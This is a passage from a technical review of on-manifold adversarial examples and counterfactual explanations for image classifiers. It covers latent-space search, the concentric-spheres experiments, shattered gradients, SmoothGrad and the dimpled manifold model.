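The part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold is perpendicular to every column of J, so Jᵀ maps it to zero and only the part along the manifold remains.

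Suppose a portrait can change in three directions: lighter hair, a darker cheek and faint pixel noise. The gradient of the "blond" score in these directions is (1, 5, 40), so adding noise raises the score fastest. The generator can change the hair and the cheek but cannot produce the noise. If it has one latent coordinate for each change it can make, its Jacobian has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the latent gradient is (1, 5). The search can no longer add noise, so it mostly darkens the cheek. The steep slope in the cheek direction may exist only for this portrait, but the constraint does not remove it, because it limits only the directions of change, regardless of how far the slope continues in each.

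The search direction also depends on how the generator scales its coordinates. If its first coordinate changes the hair three times as fast, the first column becomes (3, 0, 0), and the image moves in proportion to (9, 5, 0). The search now changes the hair most, although the classifier is the same. Peng and colleagues point out that J Jᵀ is a true perpendicular projection only if the columns of J have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Zaher and colleagues warn that latent distances do not reflect distances on the manifold, so the nearest flip in latent space may not be the nearest realistic image.

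Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, prove more generally that, for smooth, invertible generators, gradient descent in latent space is equivalent to gradient descent on the data manifold, up to errors that shrink with the square of the step size. This holds when distances on the manifold are those carried over from latent space. They use the result to design proteins, and they argue that the objective is smoother in latent space, so a search is less likely to get stuck there. However, an invertible change of coordinates doesn't change any image's score, so it can widen or narrow an irregular region but cannot remove it.

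In practice, the constraint can also fail to keep the search on the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) warns that plain gradient steps in latent space may reach regions where the generator extrapolates beyond its training data and produces unrealistic results.

Peng and colleagues studied model inversion, an attack that uses a trained classifier to reconstruct typical members of a class, such as a particular person's face. They measured how much of the gradient lies along the manifold by dividing the length of its perpendicular projection onto the manifold by its full length. For a random direction in a space of d pixel values and a manifold of dimension k, this ratio is about √(k/d), or 0.1 if k is 100 and d is 10,000. The gradients of ordinarily trained classifiers had only slightly higher ratios.

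This supports the view of Dombrowski and colleagues that most of the gradient points off the manifold, and it explains why the constraint makes such a visible difference. But if the part along the manifold is barely larger than chance would produce, some of it may be noise.

### A pocket on the manifold

A score that depends on one variable shows how a minimal search can fail even with a perfect generator. Let t measure how much lighter the hair in a portrait is than in the original, where t = 0, and assume that every value of t gives a realistic picture. A positive score means "not blond". Suppose that

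f(t) = 0.5 − t − 0.6·exp(−((t − 0.1)/0.02)²)

The sum of the first two terms falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 0.5. The last term adds a narrow dip around t = 0.1. The score first becomes negative near t = 0.088, then is positive again from about 0.113 until 0.5. A minimal search therefore returns t = 0.088, in a negative interval about 0.025 wide. A reader would conclude that this classifier labels slightly lighter hair "blond", but at t = 0.2 the label is "not blond" again.

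The pocket also attracts searches that follow the gradient. At t = 0.08, the score falls about 23 times as fast as on the broad slope. The score is rising at t = 0.12, so a search that overshoots to that point turns back towards the pocket on its next step.

The chance of finding a pocket grows with the number of directions searched. Suppose a portrait can change in 100 independent directions, and each has a 1% chance of containing a pocket closer than the broad boundary. The chance that at least one direction contains such a pocket is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A search for the smallest change tends to select that direction, even if no other direction contains one. Real directions are not independent, so this only illustrates the effect, but researchers have proved a related bound for data on two concentric spheres.

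An imperfect search may miss the pocket. Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 random points at each distance for their images, which would hit a pocket occupying a millionth of the shell only about 0.5% of the time. Random searches such as C-CHVAE may therefore be safer than an exact search with the same objective, but only because they fail to minimise it exactly.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also use a measure that could detect a pocket. They call a counterfactual connected if a chain of short steps leads from it to a correctly classified real example without changing the predicted class. A counterfactual at t = 0.088 would fail this test if the nearest such example lay beyond t = 0.5 and the steps were short enough. But they use connectedness to evaluate finished counterfactuals, not as part of the objective that the search minimises.

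### Smoothing and its cost

One remedy is to average out the dip. Bender and colleagues propose smoothing the classifier's gradient, which amounts to taking the gradient of a smoothed score, and they approximate this in practice with a second model. In the one-dimensional example, smoothing replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve of standard deviation σ as the weights. The steady decline stays the same because higher and lower neighbours cancel out. The depth of the dip falls from 0.6 to

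0.6 × 0.02 / √(0.02² + 2σ²)

With σ = 0.1, the remaining depth is about 0.084.

| t | Original score | Smoothed score (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.449 |
| 0.05 | 0.449 | 0.376 |
| 0.10 | −0.200 | 0.316 |
| 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.249 |
| 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.188 |
| 0.60 | −0.100 | −0.100 |

The smoothed score falls throughout and crosses zero only once, near t = 0.5. Much less smoothing would also have removed the pocket, since any σ above about 0.016 is enough.

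The smoothed score must also determine where the search stops. A search that follows the smoothed slope in small steps but stops as soon as the original score turns negative will still stop near 0.088. The algorithm of Bender and colleagues checks the original classifier after each step, so it can steer a search away from a pocket in another direction, such as the darker cheek, but protects less against one along the search's path. With a stricter stopping threshold of −0.25, the search would pass this pocket, whose lowest score is about −0.2, and continue to t = 0.75.

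Smoothing can also remove a rule that the classifier has learned correctly. Suppose the same formula describes a loan classifier, with t measuring a rise in income and a positive score meaning refusal. The bank runs a subsidised scheme for people in a narrow income band, and the classifier has correctly learned to accept every applicant between t = 0.088 and t = 0.113. With σ = 0.1, smoothing removes this rule just as it removed the quirk. The explanation then gives t = 0.5 as the target, although a much smaller rise would have qualified the applicant for the scheme.

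Along t alone, the rule and the quirk have the same shape, but only the rule's dip recurs for other applicants, so averaging over other features too can help separate them. Suppose the quirk is equally narrow in a second feature, while the rule holds for any value of that feature. Smoothing along both features then shrinks the quirk twice and the rule only once. With σ = 0.012, the rule keeps a depth of about 0.46, and the score at t = 0.1 is still negative. The quirk's depth shrinks to about 0.35, which is too shallow to flip the decision. With σ = 0.1, both dips disappear. A suitable σ therefore depends on how narrow the model's genuine rules are, which the person asking for an explanation usually doesn't know.

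## Experiments that search for errors along the data manifold

The narrow dip in the "blond" score was a made-up example, and only experiments can show whether trained classifiers have anything like it. Such experiments need an exact description of the manifold, so that no flip can come from an unrealistic image, and the true label of every changed input. Photographs rarely come with either, so researchers have started with artificial data and moved towards real images, losing some certainty at each step.

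### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset from two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier receives a point's coordinates and has to decide which sphere the point comes from. The two spheres are the whole manifold, so measuring a point's distance from the centre is enough to tell whether the point is on the manifold.

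Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes when tested on 10 million random points from each sphere. They then searched for mistakes without leaving the sphere. Their program takes a small step from a starting point in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, then rescales the new point to the original length, which puts it back on the sphere. It repeats this up to 1,000 times and stops at the first error. The true class is the same everywhere on a sphere, so any change in the predicted class is adversarial by the true label, however far the search has moved.

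The search found errors close to ordinary points. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a point to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The true mean may be smaller, since the search is not guaranteed to find the nearest error.

These errors are extremely rare, but they aren't isolated points. Gilmer and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the 500-dimensional space. In a random slice, the decision boundary ran between the two spheres. In a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere. The errors are also unrepresentative of the model, which classifies almost every point on the spheres correctly.

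A counterfactual search would have one more option, because it could also return a point on the other sphere, which would be a correct flip. Every point on the inner sphere has an outer point exactly 0.3 away, straight outwards. Since the nearest error is only about 0.18 away, the smallest change that flips the decision would typically be the error. (A search that moves in small steps along the manifold could not cross the gap between the spheres at all, so it could find only errors.)

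But when Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on spheres with only 100 dimensions, the nearest errors were about 0.7 away, much further than the other sphere. With 90 dimensions or fewer, searches from 100 starting points found no errors in the fully trained networks, although some may still exist.

### Why rare errors are close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a small but constant error rate on these spheres has errors near most points, whatever its architecture. Let p be its accuracy on the inner sphere, E the set of inner points it misclassifies, and d(E) the average distance from a random inner point to the nearest member of E. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

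d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p) / √n)

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The proof first shows that a classifier's errors are farthest from the other points on the sphere when they form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. It then uses the fact that, in high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 500, that is about 0.045, so almost the whole sphere lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever pole one chooses. A cap containing 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.104. A typical point has a height near zero, so it is only about 0.10 from an error. In three dimensions, a cap containing 1% of the sphere starts at a height of 0.98, and the average point is more than one radius away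 from it.

The O in the theorem leaves a constant factor open. The proof sketch includes a factor of √2, but simulations with actual caps match the formula without it, which gives these limits:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error (n = 500) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 |

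Errors are as far away as the other sphere only in the last row. If a classifier misclassifies more than about one inner point in 100 billion, the nearest error is, on average, closer than the nearest genuine change of class. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the theorem allows.

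The theorem depends on the symmetry of the sphere, so it does not carry over to handwritten digits, which vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits, though digits are on average 6.59 away from it. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors were on average 1.3 away. An adversarially trained network had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away. These distances include those to unrealistic images, but they show that geometry alone does not make such close errors unavoidable for a digit classifier.

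### A network whose boundary has a formula

To see how a network can be so accurate and still have these errors, Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler one whose score, after a rotation of the coordinates, is

f(x) = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

Here z is the rotated input, the α values are learned, and a positive score means the network predicts the outer sphere. The network makes no errors if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1.

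With 50 million training points, the network learned a perfect boundary, so errors on the manifold are avoidable for this task, given enough data and a suitable model. With one million training points, the network still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its α values were wrong. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this network, possibly because they come from two training runs. The main text gives 325 wrong values out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, whereas a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. A later passage gives 80% and 10⁻¹¹, which fits the caption, since 394 out of 500 is 79%. In both versions, the boundary is badly distorted, but errors are too rare for any practical test to find.

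The wrong α values cause few errors on random points because they cancel out. Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate on the inner sphere as Φ(μ/σ), where μ is the sum of the (αᵢ − 1), σ² is twice the sum of their squares, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Suppose half the α values are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong. Then μ = −100, σ ≈ 11.4, and the estimated error rate is about 10⁻¹⁸. A random point spreads its length evenly over all the coordinates, so the α values average to 0.8, which is low enough to be harmless. A search can shift the length into the coordinates where α is 1.1 until the α-weighted sum of squared coordinates exceeds 1.

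Ordinary training does not correct this. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with a perfect boundary and kept training it, its average loss fell, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Training minimises the average loss, which hardly changes when a few extremely rare points are misclassified.

### Letters, digits, clothes and faces

Stutz and colleagues ran a similar search on images. They count an on-manifold example as adversarial only if its true label stays the same. Their synthetic dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The program that draws the letters is an exact generator, so every image it draws is on the manifold. Its latent coordinates specify the letter, typeface and transformation.

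They also used handwritten digits (EMNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity portraits that the classifier had to label male or female (CelebA). No exact generator exists for these, so they trained a VAE-GAN for each class, which combines a variational autoencoder with the second network of a GAN. For an image with latent code z and label y, their attack looks for the latent change ζ that solves

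maximise loss(f(g(z + ζ)), y) subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for every coordinate i

Stutz and colleagues attacked 2,500 test images with a program that takes up to 40 gradient steps and stops when the predicted label changes. They found on-manifold adversarial examples in all four datasets, although these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. In FONTS, the attack changed how a letter was transformed. In the other datasets, it made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

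For comparison, Stutz and colleagues attacked 1,000 images directly in pixel space, then looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each result. For the letters, this was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. The result was the same for the digits, where they approximated the manifold with a flat surface through 50 similar images. This agrees with the geometric argument of Dombrowski and colleagues. Stutz and colleagues add that if a classifier's loss is constant along the manifold around an image, its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold, but on-manifold adversarial examples show that the loss is not constant everywhere.

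The on-manifold attack also became less successful as the classifiers improved. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error and the attack's success rate fell together, most clearly for letters and digits. The success rate of the pixel attack barely changed. The pattern also held for other network designs and attacks.

These experiments show that adversarial examples exist within a short latent distance, but not that they are closer than genuine changes of class. A generator that produces only 5s cannot turn a 5 into a 6, so the search could not find an image whose true class had changed. A counterfactual explainer needs a generator that covers all classes. When Stutz and colleagues used one, with a tighter limit of 0.1 on each latent coordinate, the true class of some images did change.

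Even separate generators do not guarantee the true label. The letters in FONTS can rotate by up to 90 degrees either way, and an H on its side looks much like an I. The letter program would still label it an H, although the true label is defined as the most probable letter given the image.

### Flips that come from a faulty generator

A learned generator can change the classifier's prediction by producing a malformed image. The search selects for images that confuse the classifier, and malformed images often do. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their learned generators sometimes leave the true manifold. One produced an irregular A, and most of the adversarial portraits were not very realistic. On-manifold adversarial examples also exist for the exact letter generator, which does not have this problem, but the success rates on the other datasets may be too high.

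In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN that takes a class as input, then searched its latent space for images that a classifier would assign to a different class. They attacked two digit classifiers that had certified defences, which guarantee mathematically that pixel changes below a certain size cannot alter the decision on many of the images. For each digit and classifier, they generated 1,000 images that the classifier mislabelled. Five people then labelled each image to check its class, and could reject it as not a valid digit.

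The majority agreed with the intended class for 86.6% of the images that fooled one classifier and 88.8% for the other, so the generator may have failed to produce the intended class in roughly one case in eight. Agreement was much lower for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%.

An image can clearly show a 4 and still contain strokes that nobody would write. When Song and colleagues paired their images with real digits, people picked out the generated one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human labels therefore show that most of these flips were adversarial by the true label, but not that the images were on the manifold.

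Attacks that use more recent generators still produce images that people rate as less real than unaltered photographs. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six attacks on an adversarially trained classifier of everyday photographs, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models. The 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fazlija and colleagues had decided to count an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. For all six attacks, the difference was much larger. The most convincing, a diffusion-based attack called AdvPP, scored −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real photographs, and fooled the classifier on only 8% of the images.

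Another attack, ACA, explicitly searches along a low-dimensional manifold inside a diffusion model. Its images scored −1.16, compared with 0.72 for real photographs, and were often entirely new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. Robust classifiers may require larger changes than ordinary ones, which could make the attacks look worse. Participants judged only whether an image had been modified, so we can't tell from their ratings whether its true label had changed.

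Automated measures of realism disagreed with human judgement. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight common measures into one score, on which a colour-based attack called NCF ranked first and AdvPP ranked second to last. People ranked AdvPP above NCF, which they found the most obvious of the six attacks. A good automated score is therefore weak evidence that a counterfactual is on the manifold.

The faulty-generator problem does not arise for detectors of AI-generated images, because every picture a generator produces is by definition a generated image, even if it is malformed. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes an attack that adjusts the initial noise from which the image generator Stable Diffusion produces a picture, until a detector no longer recognises the result as generated. As on the spheres, the true label cannot change.

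### Adversarial training and the choice of directions

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether robust classifiers also have fewer errors along the manifold. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (ImageNet), and compared a standard pixel attack with the same kind of attack in the latent space of a generator. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under each attack, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

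| Data and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial (pixels) | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (pixels) | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial (pixels) | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

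Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. Their results support this for all three adversarially trained classifiers, but for ordinary classifiers only on CIFAR-10. The comparison is also uneven, because the off-manifold attack is limited by how much it changes pixel brightness and the on-manifold attack by how far it moves in latent space. A looser latent limit would make the on-manifold attack look stronger.

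Their second experiment compares both attacks under the same limit on total pixel change. They computed the directions in which the CIFAR-10 images vary most and least, then restricted each attack to one group. Attacks using the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 12%, while those using the 500 directions of least variation reduced it only to 22%. This is better evidence that classifiers are vulnerable along realistic directions. However, the directions of greatest variation only roughly approximate the manifold, because adding a broad pattern of light and dark to a photograph does not necessarily produce another plausible photograph.

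The table does show that robustness to pixel noise gives little protection in latent space. The adversarially trained MNIST network kept 95.51% accuracy under the pixel attack but only 15.53% under the latent one. A network trained on latent attacks had the opposite weakness, with 96.78% accuracy against latent attacks and 2.11% against pixel attacks. In a simplified mathematical model, Xiao and colleagues trace this to the directions each method favours. A pixel attack does the most damage in directions where the data barely vary, so adversarial training concentrates on those and neglects the directions in which realistic images differ.

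### Are they just generalisation errors?

Stutz and colleagues claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. Gilmer and colleagues take a similar view of the spheres, where the theorem implies that most errors are close to some correctly classified point. Adversarial examples on the spheres are not a special kind of error that a detector could recognise.

If the claim is right, training on these examples should make a classifier more accurate. Stutz and colleagues tested this with on-manifold adversarial training, which repeatedly searches the latent space for images the classifier gets wrong and trains on them with the original labels. Accuracy on the letters improved considerably, especially when training images were scarce. The benefit was smaller for digits and faded for clothing, where the learned generators fit the data less well. The benefit returned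 when they replaced the generator with rotations, shifts and similar simple transformations chosen to fool the classifier. With a single generator for all classes, accuracy fell slightly because too many of the generated images had changed class and carried the wrong label.

Xiao and colleagues obtained mixed results with similar training. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 74.72% to 78.10% on ImageNet, barely changed on MNIST, and fell from 91.80% to 78.93% on CIFAR-10. The generator may have produced poor or mislabelled images for CIFAR-10, since valid, correctly labelled ones would be unlikely to lower accuracy that much, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this. The claim is thus best supported where the manifold is known most accurately.

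Even where the claim is true, a high test score does not guarantee that a minimal counterfactual will be sound. People usually measure generalisation by how often a classifier fails on random test inputs, whereas the search for a counterfactual specifically targets the rare inputs that random testing misses. The sphere network made no errors on 20 million random inputs, yet a short search from an ordinary point found one.

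The claim also doesn't establish whether an error reflects something the model relies on broadly. Checking whether other classifiers make the same mistake provides a clue. Song and colleagues took images that fooled one adversarially trained digit network, kept those whose labels people had confirmed, and gave them to five other classifiers. Those classifiers labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the images correctly, so most of the errors were peculiar to the first network. The method may exaggerate this, because it favours images that an auxiliary classifier labels correctly, and such images are less likely to fool other classifiers. But Stutz and colleagues also found that attacks designed for one network often failed on another. On images of digits and clothing, success rates of 80% or more could drop to 10% or less.

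Other researchers emphasise how well such attacks transfer. Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023), in *OMG-ATTACK*, argue that on-manifold attacks work on unseen models because they depend more on the data than on the particular model. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports strong transfer for changes in the latent space of a diffusion model's autoencoder, and the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes manifold-constrained attacks that transfer substantially better than earlier unrestricted ones. These findings do not necessarily conflict with those of Song and colleagues, because an attack can transfer better than other attacks and still fail on most other models. Transfer is also ambiguous evidence, because every classifier may misclassify a malformed image.

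*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) shows in two cases how errors can reflect a broader weakness. It used computer-rendered images of vehicles seen from known angles, so the researchers could describe each error in ordinary terms. In one case, the network had trained on pickup trucks seen from 10 to 30 degrees above the horizontal. Starting from a view at 30 degrees, the search found an error at about 39 degrees, within a region of unfamiliar viewpoints that the network misclassified.

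The other search stayed within the range of angles used in training and led the network to label a luxury SUV a "box truck". The altered images often showed a reflection on the side of the vehicle. When Mahler and colleagues checked the training data, they found that reflections were rare but commonly led the network to make this mistake. Like the beard in the portrait example, the reflection doesn't change the true label, but the network responds to it in many images.

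## Measurements of why classifiers vary locally

The errors found along the data manifold could have several causes. The architecture of deep networks may make them irregular, training may leave some directions unconstrained, the model may use features that people overlook, or it may have seen too few examples. The remedy depends on the cause, since smoothing can suit irregularities caused by the architecture, but it would be a mistake to smooth away a feature that the model relies on throughout the data. Some of these causes apply mainly to unrealistic inputs, so they cannot explain why a search confined to the manifold goes wrong.

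### Shattered gradients

Many image classifiers consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's score is a linear function of the input, so its gradient is constant. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps. The network therefore divides the input space into regions, each with its own gradient, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

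Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, examined how this affects untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest network takes a single number as input and has 200 units in each layer. They computed its slope at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the slope at one point was almost no help in predicting the slope at the next.

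They also derived how fast the correlation disappears. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every unit along it is switched on. Suppose that each input switches on half the units in a layer, and that two inputs have a quarter of the units on in common, as they would if coin flips decided. With L layers, a share (1/2)ᴸ of the paths is active for one input and (1/4)ᴸ for both. Different paths have uncorrelated random weights, so only the common paths make the two gradients similar. The correlation is

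(1/4)ᴸ / (1/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections slow the decay in correlation. They add a layer's input, unchanged, to its output, so half of the new gradient is a copy of the old one and the other half has lost half its correlation. Each layer multiplies the correlation by the average of 1 and 1/2, so after L layers it is (3/4)ᴸ, or about 0.056 for ten layers. Most networks with skip connections also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. The correlation then falls only in proportion to 1/(β√L), where β is the weight given to each layer's own contribution. For a network of 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. Without skip connections, it would be almost zero. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs.

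These rates apply to typical pairs of inputs, not to neighbours. Two almost identical photographs switch on almost the same units, so their gradients can agree closely even in a very deep network. The width of a pocket is determined by how far apart the photographs must be before their gradients stop agreeing closely, and the formula does not give that distance.

A jumping gradient also may not produce a pocket deep enough to flip a decision. Suppose a line is divided into pieces 0.001 wide, and the slope on each piece is +10 or −10 at random. Each piece then raises or lowers the score by 0.01. After 100 pieces, most of these changes have cancelled out, and the score has typically moved by about 0.1, whereas a steady slope of 10 would have moved it by 1. Shattering therefore matters most for inputs already near the decision boundary and for searches that follow the gradient from point to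 point.

The derivation does not use the data, so it predicts irregularity both on and off the manifold. A generator does not remove this irregularity, because where the pixel gradient jumps along the manifold, the latent gradient usually jumps too.

Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering, but evidence from trained networks suggests that some randomness remains. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that an image classifier's gradient at a given photograph varies considerably with the random weights from which training starts. They compared different networks on the same photograph, so their result does not directly measure pockets, which are differences between neighbouring photographs in the same network.

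Rynkiewicz (2022) attributes more of the local variation to the data, arguing in *Deep networks with ReLU activation functions can be smooth statistical models* that if the data are smooth, a ReLU network fitted to them will be differentiable in a suitable sense, despite the kinks in its units.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the vision transformers it tested, ViT-Base, DeiT3 and EVA-02, use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. With smooth activations, the score has no flat pieces and its gradient never jumps, but the gradient can still change very quickly, since a rounded corner may be almost as sharp as a kink. Attention may add instability too. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*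 (2026) cites a finding that standard attention layers are not Lipschitz continuous, which means there is no fixed limit on how fast their output can change. Neither the smooth activations nor this property of attention determines how irregular a trained transformer is among realistic images. The rates that Balduzzi and colleagues derived do not apply to these transformers, because their proof counts units that are either on or off.

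### Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs

If the gradient at a single point is unreliable, an average over its neighbours may be better. Smilkov and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as SmoothGrad, a way of producing clearer maps of the pixels that matter to a classifier. The method adds random noise to the image N times and averages the gradients:

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As N grows, the average approaches the gradient of the smoothed score. The same kind of smoothing removed the pocket in the one-dimensional "blond" example. Smoothing also limits how quickly the gradient can change. If the original score changes at a rate of at most K, the gradient of the smoothed score changes at a rate of at most a constant times K/σ, so doubling σ halves the limit.

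SmoothGrad's random error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many gradients. In practice, people use few samples. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster method called SmoothDiff. By the chain rule, a network's gradient is a product of one matrix per layer. The matrices of the linear layers are the same for every input, so SmoothDiff splits the average across the network and averages only the matrices of the nonlinear layers. Hill and colleagues report that this makes it over a hundred times faster. But an average of products generally equals the product of the averages only if the factors vary independently, so splitting the average can introduce an error that more samples would not remove.

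*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the on-off decisions inside a network with softer ones that a formula can compute directly, so it needs no sampling. It applies this method to both convolutional networks and transformers.

SmoothGrad often works well, but this doesn't prove that shattering was the problem. It performs best when the noise is about 10–20% of the signal, which is enough to push an image across the decision boundary. Averaging may therefore help because it includes gradients from near the boundary, where the classifier's preference between two classes changes most. Zeid and Bender (2026) found in *SCE-LITE-HQ* that both SmoothGrad and SmoothDiff improved a search for counterfactuals, but this result doesn't explain why averaging helps.

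Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptGrad* that SmoothGrad users usually choose the noise level σ by hand or by a rule of thumb, and that some noisy samples fall outside the valid range of the inputs, which adds noise to the result. Even samples within that range are almost always off the manifold, so SmoothGrad averages over many images that a search limited to realistic images would never visit. This averaging may hide a pocket along the manifold, but it may also hide a real dependence that holds only for clean photographs. Adding the noise to a generator's latent code instead would keep the samples realistic if the generator is good.

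Every smoothed gradient is the gradient of a function slightly different from the classifier. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) measures this difference by comparing the average amount of rapid variation in the original and smoothed functions. Making the explanation simpler increases the difference. The size of the difference cannot be used to determine whether the variation that smoothing removed was accidental.

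### Directions that training leaves free

Shattering alone doesn't explain why attacks in pixel space, such as the panda's noise, succeed so easily and look so unlike the target class. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a geometric explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Training checks a classifier only on real images, so it doesn't constrain what the network does in directions that leave the manifold. In their model, the manifold is like a horizontal sheet with images of cats and guacamole scattered over it. The decision boundary first moves close to the whole sheet, then forms shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the guacamole. With a steep vertical gradient, shallow dimples are enough to classify each image confidently, but a tiny vertical step then takes a cat across the boundary, into a region of images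 that the network labels "guacamole" even though they look nothing like it.

To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image with a flat surface derived from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then measured how much of an ordinary attack lay along this surface and how much that part contributed to the change in the classifier's output. In another experiment, they restricted every step of the attack to the surface. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the distance expected if the score were linear around each image and the attack followed the score's gradient.

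| Data | Part of the attack's length along the manifold | Part of its effect | Distance when restricted to the manifold | Distance expected for a linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27% | 8% | 3.6 times as far | 3.7 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% | 4% | 6.2 times as far | 5.6 times |
| ImageNet | 18% | 2% | 5.7 times as far | 5.5 times |

Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed only 1–3% more distance than unrestricted ones. Shamir and colleagues correctly conclude that the networks change their classification primarily through the off-manifold part of an attack. But the small effect of the on-manifold part is about what would be expected from simple geometry. When an attack follows the gradient of a linear score, a part with 27% of the attack's length has 0.27², or about 7%, of its effect.

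The restricted attacks also moved roughly as far as a linear score would require. They would have needed much less distance if they had regularly found nearby pockets, so the typical attack in these experiments seems to have crossed a broad slope. This fits the pictures, in which a restricted attack turned a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings. The averages could still hide a few much shorter flips, and an attack that follows the gradient can miss a pocket to one side of its path.

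The dimpled manifold model convincingly explains why classifiers are vulnerable off the manifold. It explains much less about errors on the manifold, where it assumes that training places the boundary on the correct side of the images and that broad dimples also cover the space between them. It does not explain why a realistic image near a training example would fall on the wrong side of the boundary. It also cannot account for the errors on the concentric spheres, where only one direction at each point leads off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues say it is also an open problem why adversarial examples so often transfer between different networks.

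Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training protects poorly against latent attacks, and the model does help explain why. In this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so an attack has to move further off the manifold, but the distance to the boundary along the manifold hardly changes.

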